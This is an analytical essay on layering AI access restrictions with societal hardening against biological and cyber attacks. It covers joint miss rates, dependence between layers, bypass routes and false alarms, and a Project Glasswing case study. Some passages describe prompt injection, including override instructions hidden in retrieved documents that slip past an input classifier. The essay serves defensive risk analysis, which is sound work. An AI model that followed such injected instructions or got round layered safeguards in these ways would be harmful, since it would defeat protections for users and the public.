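# Combining AI access restrictions with societal hardening: when layers of protection multiply and when they fail together

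## The layers and the argument for stacking them

Access restrictions and societal hardening are two ways of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from helping people carry out biological and cyber attacks. An access restriction keeps a dangerous AI capability from some users, as when a company decides who may use its model and for what, or a government controls the computing power that such models need. Hardening changes the world outside the model so that an attacker with AI help still fails or does less damage. None of these measures is reliable alone. The usual argument for them is that they work as successive layers, each of which catches part of what the others let through.

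A layer here is a safeguard that can stop an attack by itself. Its miss rate is the fraction of attacks reaching it that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate, the fraction of attacks that every layer fails to stop, matters most to the people under attack.

Suppose someone with a little training in biology wants to cause an outbreak and asks a commercial AI model for help. The developer requires proof of identity for access to its more capable models. The model is trained to refuse such questions, and a separate program called a classifier reads the conversation and flags dangerous content. After repeated flags, the developer closes the account. These measures are model gating. If the attacker gets an answer anyway and also wants to train a specialised biological model, they have to rent chips, and the cloud company may have to check its customer and report large jobs. This layer is control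 of computing power. The attacker then orders synthetic DNA. The supplier compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who is buying, and sellers of reagents and equipment may make their own checks. If the attacker still manages to release a pathogen, the remaining layers are disease surveillance, contact tracing and quarantine, and then stockpiles of vaccines and drugs. Everything from the checks on the DNA order onward is hardening.

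### Gating, computing power and hardening

Model gating is a developer's control over who may use a model and for what, through identity checks, refusals, classifiers and account bans. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses a biological example, a filter that blocks requests about virology and the model's answers to them. The filter also denies this help to students and scientists who work on disease. In a cyber example, a developer bans a customer it finds using its model to break into computer systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence on advanced AI for governments, says that AI companies frequently disable accounts they catch in criminal activity. Both kinds of gating work only while the developer holds the model, so neither covers open weights, the parameters of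 a model that anyone can download and run.

Controls on computing power restrict who may buy or rent AI chips in large numbers, or require those customers to disclose what they run. To take two hypothetical examples, a rule in biology might make a cloud company report any customer who trains a large model on genetic data, and in cybersecurity the company might cut off a customer who runs thousands of copies of an AI agent to search other people's networks for weaknesses. Bernardi and colleagues claim only that reporting the use of computing power can indicate in advance where new capabilities are likely to arise. A report stops nothing until somebody acts on it, so reporting counts as a layer only when combined with the power to refuse or halt the job.

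Hardening covers layers outside the AI model that make attacks harder to carry out or less harmful. The standard examples are screening DNA orders in biology and patching software in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues sort such measures by how they help society handle a shock. Some help resist it, such as DNA screening and two-factor authentication. Others help absorb it, such as quarantine during an outbreak or isolating infected machines from the rest of a network. Medical stockpiles and offline backups help with recovery, and incident reporting helps institutions adapt before the next attack.

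The stacking argument tends to overlook that a refusal either stops an attack or does not, whereas a vaccine stockpile makes an outbreak smaller. To give the stockpile a miss rate, one has to choose a level of harm, such as a number of deaths, and ask how often attacks exceed it with the stockpile in place. The miss rate therefore depends on the level chosen, since the same stockpile might prevent most very large outbreaks but hardly any small ones.

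### Reason's model

The picture behind the argument comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, looked at disasters including the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Each had several causes, all necessary and none sufficient. Reason drew an organisation as five planes, one behind another: senior decision makers, line managers, the preconditions of work (such as trained staff and sound equipment), the work itself, and the defences. An accident needed a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences, and in a well-protected system an isolated unsafe act had a "vanishingly small" chance of getting through.

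*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the planes in Reason's model to an evening in a pub in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched them on a napkin and Reason added the holes. In the early 1990s, Rob Lee suggested comparing the planes to slices of cheese. Reason then used the image in a simplified version of the model for doctors, who knew less about accident research than people in aviation or nuclear power did. In that version, published in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), each defence has holes that are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

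Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and rule-breaking of people at the controls, and their effects are mostly short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build into the system, such as understaffing, unworkable procedures or unreliable alarms, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason supported his emphasis on latent conditions with figures from the American nuclear industry. An analysis of 180 reports of significant events identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these, and most of the others came from maintenance or management decisions.

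This part of the model fits poorly with how people now use it. A single decision to cut staff can weaken the inspection, the alarm and the response to the alarm at once. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another in pursuit of a goal that seemed sensible to them. The slices in Reason's own examples therefore often fail from shared causes, and a reader who concludes only that more slices mean fewer accidents misses most of what Reason was trying to explain.

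Reason also made the model for accidents, where nobody is looking for the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on the metaphor in health care, describes holes that open and close at random and contrasts this with deliberate action. Larouzee and Le Coze note that Reason's classification of unsafe acts did include sabotage, as one kind of violation. But the hazard in the diagram is something like a wrong dose or a pressure surge, which takes whatever path is open, whereas an attacker can test a slice, learn where it is solid, and try somewhere else.

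### Defence in depth, from reactors to AI

Wreathall's planes drew on an idea that nuclear engineers already had, defence in depth, which means a sequence of layers that limits how far an incident can progress. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the principles. The layers should be independent, so that a common cause (one event or condition that makes several layers fail) cannot overcome them together. They should also differ in design, and there should be backups. Some agencies count two layers, prevention and mitigation, and others count as many as five. Designers have to build in the independence that the agencies ask for.

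Writers on AI have adopted this vocabulary. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and compares them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although none is fully effective. It adds that the layers for AI will include controls outside the model, such as those on laboratory equipment and reagents. The comparison with infection has the same limitation as the cheese model, because a virus cannot plan a way around the defences as an attacker can. The report considers layering suited to accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but generally insufficient for more complex systemic risks.

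An update that November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) lists the layers in order: model training, safeguards at deployment such as classifiers, monitoring after deployment, and finally societal resilience. The 2026 report gives resilience its own section in the chapter on risk management and again describes it as a layer of defence in depth, this time at the level of society. AI companies also use the concept: Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in connection with misuse.

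Bernardi and colleagues give the fullest account of how the outer layers relate to the inner ones. They describe a chain of five steps in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage results. Access restrictions belong with the interventions at the first two steps, which change the capability or its spread. Bernardi and colleagues call interventions at the last three steps "adaptation", which is close to hardening but also includes compensation after the event and laws that deter misuse.

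Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff names and contact details harder to find, which they call avoidance. For defence, it can train employees to recognise such emails and limit who may open sensitive files. For remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less to a buyer.

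The argument for adapting as well as restricting is that restrictions will cover less and less. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 model cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, some will release models without safeguards. Small teams can remove safeguards cheaply once they have a model's weights, and thieves may get hold of models that were never meant for release. This is a good argument for hardening, but it supports only the claim that hardening will still be there when access restrictions have failed. That is a weaker claim than the one people usually draw from the Swiss cheese model.

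### The argument in four premises

The stronger claim is that imperfect layers, put in sequence, make successful attacks very rare. Spelled out, the reasoning is this:

1. Every attack must pass every layer.
2. Each layer stops a known fraction of the attacks that reach it.
3. The layers fail independently, so that the failure of one says nothing about whether another will fail.
4. These fractions stay put when attackers respond to the layers and when somebody adds a new one.

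Therefore the miss rates multiply, and the joint miss rate is their product.

Dung and Mai use invented numbers to show how much it matters whether failures are independent. They are writing about techniques that keep AI systems themselves from causing harm, but the same arithmetic applies here. In their example, one good technique fails one time in a hundred, and ten poor techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. In the second case, nine of the techniques add nothing, and the stack fails ten times as often as the one good technique.

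The assumption that every attack must pass every layer is false for some attacks. In the invented case above, an attacker who has no use for a specialised model never meets the cloud company's check, and one who works without AI meets only the hardening. A layer counts towards the product only for attacks that have to pass through it, so a list of all existing safeguards can overstate the protection against a particular attack.

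The fraction of attacks that a layer stops depends on what counts as an attack. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2025 update, report developers' own tests of prompt injection, the use of specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the safeguards would miss about 7% of single tries. Using that 7% for an attacker who has ten tries would greatly understate the attacker's chance of success. For hardening, there is often no figure to use. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

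The argument for stacking layers assumes that they fail independently. The nuclear engineers' rule about common causes is meant to secure that independence, and Reason's latent conditions are ways of losing it. Adding layers does not by itself make them independent, because two safeguards with different names and owners may still depend on the same staff, software or list of known dangers.

Defenders' responses, as well as attackers', can change the fraction of attacks that each layer misses. Bernardi and colleagues list as one benefit of adaptation that a better-prepared society could let developers release more models openly. That may well be a sensible trade, but it means that a miss rate measured for model gating before hardening may not hold afterwards.

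## When miss rates can be multiplied

Independence looks like the premise that permits the multiplication. In fact miss rates multiply without it, provided that each rate describes the attacks that actually reach that layer. For three layers the rule is:

joint miss rate = (miss rate of layer 1) × (miss rate of layer 2 among attacks that passed layer 1) × (miss rate of layer 3 among attacks that passed layers 1 and 2)

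This is the chain rule of probability. Each layer's miss rate is the number of attacks that pass it divided by the number that reach it. The attacks that reach each later layer are those that passed the one before, so when the miss rates are multiplied, the intermediate counts cancel. This leaves the number of attacks that passed every layer divided by the number that arrived. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same rule from the attacker's side. They multiply the chances of completing each phase of a cyber attack, given success in the earlier phases. They point out that the formula needs no further assumption, but in choosing the numbers to put into it, they assume that correlation between the phases can be neglected.

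When people have tested each layer only on its own, they can put the separate results straight into the formula only if the layers fail independently. In that case, the second layer misses the same fraction of the attacks that got past the first as it would of all attacks.

Suppose three layers of protection, tested separately, miss 20%, 30% and 40% of attacks (these numbers are invented). If the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 2.4%. But if attacks that get past one layer are also harder for the next to stop, the second layer might miss 60% of the attacks that reach it and the third 80%. The joint miss rate would then be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

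| Illustration | Arrive | Pass layer 1 | Pass layer 2 | Pass layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 24 |
| Dependent failures | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 96 |

Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases. In the dependent case, the second layer would still miss 300 of the 1,000 attacks if it faced all of them: 120 of the 200 that the first layer missed, and 180 of the 800 that the first layer stopped. The third would still miss 400 of 1,000. Yet four times as many attacks get through all three layers as in the independent case.

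*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards on generative AI, includes a proof that the joint miss rate cannot exceed the miss rate of any single layer, because an attack that passes all of them has passed the best one. In the example, the joint rate could therefore be as high as 20%, or as low as zero if no attack gets past all three layers. The separate test results are consistent with any rate in that range. Multiplying them gives 2.4%, which is the joint rate if the layers miss attacks independently. *SAGE* calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

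In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) multiplies the miss rate of every layer after the first by a single dependence factor, which can be above or below one. A factor above one means that the layers tend to fail together, as they may when attackers differ in skill or one theft removes several safeguards. In the paper's example, a factor of two raises the second layer's miss rate from 30% to 60% and the third's from 40% to 80%. Lohn keeps the factor constant for simplicity but acknowledges that some pairs of defences will be more alike than others.

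The conditional rates in the formula are hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack. For one of them, they asked nine security experts to estimate an attacker's chance of success at each step, assuming success only at the step before. This keeps the questions manageable, but the chain rule requires assuming success at all earlier steps. The shortcut is exact if nobody can complete a step without having completed every step before it, or if the earlier steps give no further information about the chance of success. Otherwise it can miss a dependence between, say, the first step and the fourth. Murray and colleagues also tie each estimate to the AI's benchmark scores, which should capture part of what the steps have in common.

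*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists dependencies between steps and the lack of historical data among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler models of cyber risk often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which variables depend on which, can represent the dependencies these models leave out, but they require many more well-calibrated estimates.

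### Routes around the layers

The chain rule applies to barriers in series, where an attack has to get past every one. Suppose a tenth of attacks follow a plan that bypasses all three layers, and nothing else stops them. Even if the layers are independent, the fraction of all attacks that succeed is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.024, or about 12%.

Halving all three miss rates cuts the joint miss rate of the stack by a factor of eight, from 2.4% to 0.3%, but lowers the total miss rate only from 12.2% to 10.3%. Closing half of the bypass routes while leaving the original layers unchanged lowers the total to 7.3%. These figures assume that the blocked attackers then face the layers, and that nobody else switches to the bypass when the layers improve.

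Raising each layer's miss rate to account for bypasses works when the bypasses are separate. Lohn's formula makes this adjustment by counting a defence as failed whether an attacker breaks it or goes round it. But if the same tenth of attacks avoid all three layers, the layers fail together on those attacks, and multiplying the adjusted rates understates the overall miss rate. The adjusted rates are 28%, 37% and 46%, and their product is 4.8%, well under half the true figure.

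Engineers have long used diagrams to distinguish series barriers from alternative routes. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The probabilities along a branch multiply by the chain rule. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both methods assume that analysts can list the ways of failing in advance, so the calculated total leaves out any route nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for general-purpose AI.

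Murray and colleagues use three rules for combining the techniques available to an attacker:

- AND: the attacker must succeed with every technique, so the conditional probabilities multiply.
- OR: any one technique is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE: any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

With OR, an attacker who tries two independent routes, each with a 2.4% chance of success, has a 1 − 0.976² = 4.7% chance of succeeding on at least one. If the second route has a 30% chance, the total is about 32%, and strengthening the defences on the first route would barely lower it. With CHOICE, the result depends on which route the attacker picks, and therefore on what they know about the defences.

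An attack can also pass through a layer that is unable to recognise it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an invented example of an insurance company's AI assistant. When a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules, the model alone misses 40% of attempts, and adding an input classifier and an output filter lowers that to 6%. When the instruction is inside a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier does not check it, because it covers only what the user types. The model alone misses 80% of these attempts, adding the input classifier lowers that to 76%, and adding the output filter as well lowers it only to 42%. A request for a document that the user has no right to read passes all three layers every time, and only an access check on the document itself stops it.

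Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 2,000 requests of each kind and got nearly the same results as the formula. Since they had programmed the layers to fail independently, this confirms their arithmetic but isn't evidence about real layers. Their example is still a good reason to calculate a separate joint miss rate for each kind of attack.

Testing every kind of harmful task gets difficult when there are many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing a model's safeguards on a harmful task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that task, attackers probably can't get help with the others. This may work for restricting access to a single model. It seems less promising when the layers of protection include DNA suppliers and hospitals, because the task one layer is most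 likely to miss may be easy for another to stop.

### Repeated attempts

A joint miss rate of 2.4% applies to each attempt, so a hundred attempts produce 2.4 successes on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.976 to the 100th power, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one success is about 91%. At least one success is practically certain at the dependent layers' joint miss rate of 9.6%.

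The average of 2.4 successes does not depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the 91% chance of at least one success does. Suppose all 100 attempts are copies of one attack, so either all of them get through or none do. The average is still 2.4, but there is now a 2.4% chance of 100 successes and a 97.6% chance of none. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's mass attacks on a given target, such as those by self-copying worms or networks of hijacked computers, behave roughly like this. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different, and so closer to independent.

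Defenders can respond by adding layers. Lohn's formula for the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ, where p is the miss rate of each layer, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, five attempts against ten layers that each miss 43% of attacks have about a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach. Each further layer of the same quality allows about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so nine more layers would offset a thousandfold increase in attempts.

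Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in attacks. That conclusion depends heavily on the layers being independent. If the dependence factor from Lohn's earlier paper is two, each new layer misses 86% of the attacks that reach it instead of 43%, and offsetting the same thousandfold increase takes 46 more layers, which few defenders could find.

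If an attacker has to beat each layer only once and can then repeat what worked, the average numbers of tries for the layers are added, not multiplied. In the example with miss rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, an attacker who has to start over after every failure needs about 42 tries on average to get through. An attacker who can repeat what worked needs an average of 5 tries for the first layer, 3.3 for the second and 2.5 for the third, or about 11 in all.

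Against such attackers, Lohn relies on detection. Suppose that 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences, that a defence takes about 20 tries to beat, and that each try has a 5% chance of being discovered, after which the defenders repair everything. The chance that even one attacker gets through unnoticed is below 5%. If the chance of discovery doubles to 10%, the chance of an unnoticed success falls to roughly one in 100 million. Repeated tries, which helped the attackers before, now give the defenders more chances to notice them.

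### Attempts, success and harm

The joint miss rate says nothing about how many attacks people launch or how much damage a successful one does. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

Each attempt contributes its chance of success times the harm a success would do, and adding these contributions over all attempts gives the product. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) recommended much the same measure, expected annual consequences, to the US Department of Homeland Security.

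Separating the factors makes each safeguard's effect easier to see. An account ban or the threat of prosecution may reduce the number of attempts. Refusals and DNA screening reduce the chance of success. The vaccine stockpile reduces the harm per success, and describing it this way doesn't require choosing a level of harm, as defining its miss rate did. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat societal measures as lowering either the chance of success or the harm that follows.

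Improvements to different factors multiply. With 100 attempts a year, a 2.4% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success (all invented figures), the expected harm is $24 million a year. Halving each factor reduces it to $3 million. If AI tools triple the number of attempts, expected harm triples even if every layer works as well as before. Murray and colleagues split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, giving four factors, and found that no single factor accounted for most of the added risk from AI across the nine scenarios. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, so even a perfectly measured joint miss rate would leave much of the uncertainty.

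The formula also assumes that an attack's chance of success is uncorrelated with the damage it would do. Suppose that 50 attempts on large companies each have a 4% chance of success and would cost $10 million, while 50 on small companies each have a 0.8% chance and would cost $2 million. The average chance of success is 2.4% and the average cost is $6 million, which gives an expected harm of $14.4 million. The true figure is $20.8 million, because the attacks that are more likely to succeed also do more damage. Calculating each group separately and adding the results corrects the error, as does averaging the harm over successful attacks only. Cox (2008) warned in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that methods built on a similar product could mislead the people deciding which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Correlation between the factors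 is one way this can happen.

Some access restrictions fit the formula only loosely. Anterola and colleagues represent a developer's whole release policy by one multiplier on the added harm from AI. The multiplier is 1 for public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. With their illustrative figures, the release policy for a powerful cyber model would need a multiplier of about 0.015 to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing policy meets it. A single multiplier does not show whether a restriction deters attackers or makes their attacks fail.

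Clymer and colleagues model this more closely by measuring safeguards in time. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with the weeks they spend, and how many weeks such people are willing to spend. Paid testers then measure how much time the safeguards add. In this model, refusals only slow attackers down until some give up. The miss rate therefore depends on attackers' patience, and a rate measured on people who quit after two weeks would be too low for people prepared to spend a year.

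### False alarms

Every layer that can block an attack can also block a legitimate request, which gets through only if every layer allows it. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, then 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, of legitimate requests get through and the layers block 5.9%. In a hypothetical example from Darapaneni and colleagues, two classifiers together block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

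Because attacks are rare, the layers can block far more legitimate requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, three such layers block about 588 legitimate requests for every attack they face.

If three layers each block 2% of innocent requests, together they block 2% when they all block the same requests and 6% when no two block the same one. Layers that make the same mistakes therefore turn away fewer legitimate users than independent layers would, but they let more attacks through. A designer who wants different layers to catch different attacks should expect them to raise different false alarms too.

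Blocking a request only when two layers both flag it reduces false alarms. If the layers are independent and each wrongly flags 2% of requests, blocking when either flags a request wrongly blocks about 4%, while requiring both wrongly blocks 0.04%. But requiring both also lets more attacks through than either layer would alone. If the layers miss 20% and 30% of attacks, blocking when either flags a request lets 6% through, while requiring both lets 44% through.

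False alarms also limit how far defenders can follow Lohn's advice to add layers. If each layer has a 2% false-alarm rate, ten layers block 18% of legitimate requests and nineteen block 32%. That might be acceptable in exchange for withstanding a thousand times as many attacks. With the dependence factor of two, the stack would need 56 layers, which would block about two-thirds of legitimate requests if their false alarms were independent. Lohn suggests that AI could make alarms easier to investigate, so that fewer of them end in a refusal. Some hardening, such as a vaccine stockpile or a software patch, avoids the problem because it works without anyone having to identify attackers.

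## How one layer changes the value of another

When a government or company with a limited budget decides which layer to strengthen next, the best choice depends on how well the other layers already work. Two layers are substitutes if strengthening one reduces the amount of risk that strengthening the other would remove, and complements if it increases that amount.

If two layers of protection fail independently and miss shares a and b of attacks, the share that gets past both is a × b. Adding a second layer that stops half of all attacks therefore halves the risk, however strong the first layer is. But the number of successful attacks it prevents depends on the first layer. Without a first layer, it prevents 50 successes in every 100 attacks. If the first layer already stops 90% of attacks, it prevents only 5. In absolute terms the layers are substitutes, because each prevents fewer successful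 attacks as the other gets stronger.

This affects whether a layer is worth paying for. Suppose attacks would cost a country $100 million a year without protection, and the second layer costs $10 million a year (both figures are invented). On its own, the second layer saves $50 million a year, five times its cost. Behind the 90% layer, it saves $5 million, half its cost. If advocates of each layer evaluate it as though it were the only one, they will report savings of $90 million and $50 million. These add up to more than the whole loss, while the two layers together save $95 million.

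This conclusion holds even if the layers are not independent. On a fixed set of attacks, two layers together cannot stop more than the sum of what each would stop alone, because an attack that both would have stopped counts only once. Layers can be complements in absolute risk only if one changes how well the other works or changes the attacks that reach it.

If a government sets a fixed limit on risk, both layers may be necessary, even if the second one's contribution looks small in absolute terms. Suppose the government will tolerate a joint miss rate of 1%, and each layer can achieve 5% at best. Neither layer can meet the limit alone, but together they reach 0.25% if they fail independently.

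Using both layers can cost less than using one, even when one could meet the limit alone. Suppose the first halving of either layer's miss rate costs $1 million and each further halving costs twice as much as the last. Six halvings bring the joint miss rate to about 1.6%. Making all six in one layer costs $63 million, but making three in each costs $14 million. The saving depends on improvements becoming more expensive as a layer gets better, so it disappears if one layer can keep improving cheaply.

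### Delaying a capability while defenders patch

A restriction that will eventually fail can still be worth having if defenders use the delay to fix flaws. Suppose a new AI model can find and exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to the model fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. If attackers get the model on the same day as the defenders, all 1,000 flaws are open. If attackers get it six months later but nobody has fixed anything, all 1,000 are still open, and the delay has prevented only the attacks that would have happened in the meantime. If the defenders keep fixing flaws for those six months, 250 are left when attackers get the model.

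Delay and patching are complements here because neither alone reduces the number of flaws open on the attackers' first day. They are also superadditive, meaning their combined miss rate is lower than the product of their separate miss rates.

Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing, and withheld the model from the public. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other developers would soon have equally capable ones. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. A week later, nine weeks after the programme began, Anthropic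 released a public version with safeguards against cybersecurity use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026).

Organisations that could fix their own code did so quickly. Mozilla closed 423 flaws in its Firefox browser in April, up from about two dozen a month, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two*. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

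Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went far more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects itself and reported flaws to the maintainers, usually in confidence so that they could prepare a fix before attackers learned of the problem. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November on the same public dashboard:

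| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those months maintainers received about 150 reports a week and released about 23 fixes a week. At 23 fixes a week, the existing backlog would take almost four years to clear, although some of the reports are recent and others will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic had about 30,000 more candidate flaws that no outside security firm had reviewed. It also warns that users may not have installed the patches that have been released.

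By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Finding flaws was no longer the slow part. A longer restriction therefore does little good unless more people check reports and write fixes, and hiring those people would help even without a restriction.

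Critics think the programme achieved much less than its announcement promised. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, just 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher figure of 629 includes every fix a maintainer has released, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, while 217 covers only ledger entries marked "fixed". Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair privately in their own products. The open-source figures are the easiest to check, but they probably describe the programme at its slowest.

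VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But one would also expect a low number if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers knew about them, so it doesn't show whether the delay worked.

It is also unclear how much of the patching depended on the restricted model. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a less capable model that was already on general sale. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were working on their own code.

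The time available was short in any case, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In late October, a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October" became public. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also treats the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The timing is consistent with a delay that ended before most of the repairs were done, but it does not show that attackers used AI to find those flaws, or how much worse October would have been without the earlier patches.

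### Filters that lighten later work

An early layer can also help a later one by reducing its workload. Suppose a DNA supplier's staff can examine 100 orders a day and catch 90% of the dangerous orders they examine. If 400 orders a day need checking and the staff choose at random, they examine a quarter of them and miss 77.5% of the dangerous ones. A program that clears 300 harmless orders lets the staff examine all the rest, and the miss rate falls to 10%. The program blocks no dangerous orders itself, but it reduces the number that get through by a factor of almost eight.

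Mistakes by the program reduce the benefit, because an order it wrongly clears never reaches a person. If it clears a fifth of the dangerous orders, the overall miss rate is 28%, which is still much better than 77.5%. Staff who trust the program may also check less carefully, in which case it could either raise or lower their miss rate.

Project Glasswing illustrates the tradeoff in removing an early filter. Anthropic's models find software flaws, and outside security firms check some of them before maintainers see the reports. Anthropic skips this check for maintainers who ask, and had done so for 1,129 of the 1,596 reports it had sent by late May. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a faster service, which sends reports straight from the model to projects that sign up. Anthropic says human review spares maintainers from false positives but takes time, and it aims the service at projects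 that can already keep up with verified reports.

The maintainers then have to do the filtering. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Curl had already changed its rules in October because it was receiving too many reports from all sources, and KIberblick notes that it now accepts reports of less serious flaws only in public. That saves the maintainers time, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

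### Capable models and later layers

Later layers may work less well against attackers who get past model gating, because they have the model's help. Suppose hardening misses 10% of attacks by people without AI and 40% of attacks by people with it, and gating keeps 80% of attackers away from the model. Someone who tested the hardening only on unaided attackers would calculate a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. But the 20% who get past gating have AI, so the correct rate is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, if everyone who is refused gives up. If they carry on without AI, it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 16%.

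Against such persistent attackers, gating turns aided attackers into unaided ones rather than stopping them, so its value depends on how much better the hardening works against unaided attacks than aided ones. In the example, gating lowers the success rate from 40% to 16%, a drop of 24 percentage points. If better hardening misses only 1% of unaided attacks but still misses 40% of aided ones, gating lowers the rate by 31 points. If the hardening instead improves against aided attacks until it misses 10% of both kinds, gating doesn't lower the rate at all. The same hardening budget can therefore make gating more valuable or redundant, depending on which attackers the new measures stop.

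A software fix protects the users who install it, but until they do, it can help an attacker with a capable model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. Installing fixes quickly matters more as such models spread, and delaying that spread is worth more while installation is slow.

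### When one strong layer weakens the others

If layers are substitutes, a strong one gives everybody else a reason to spend less on the others. For example, a hospital might expect to lose $10 million a year to cyber attacks and be able to halve that loss with an upgrade costing $1 million a year. Without access restrictions, the upgrade saves $5 million a year, so the hospital buys it. If access restrictions prevent 90% of the attacks, the upgrade saves only $500,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the hospital declines.

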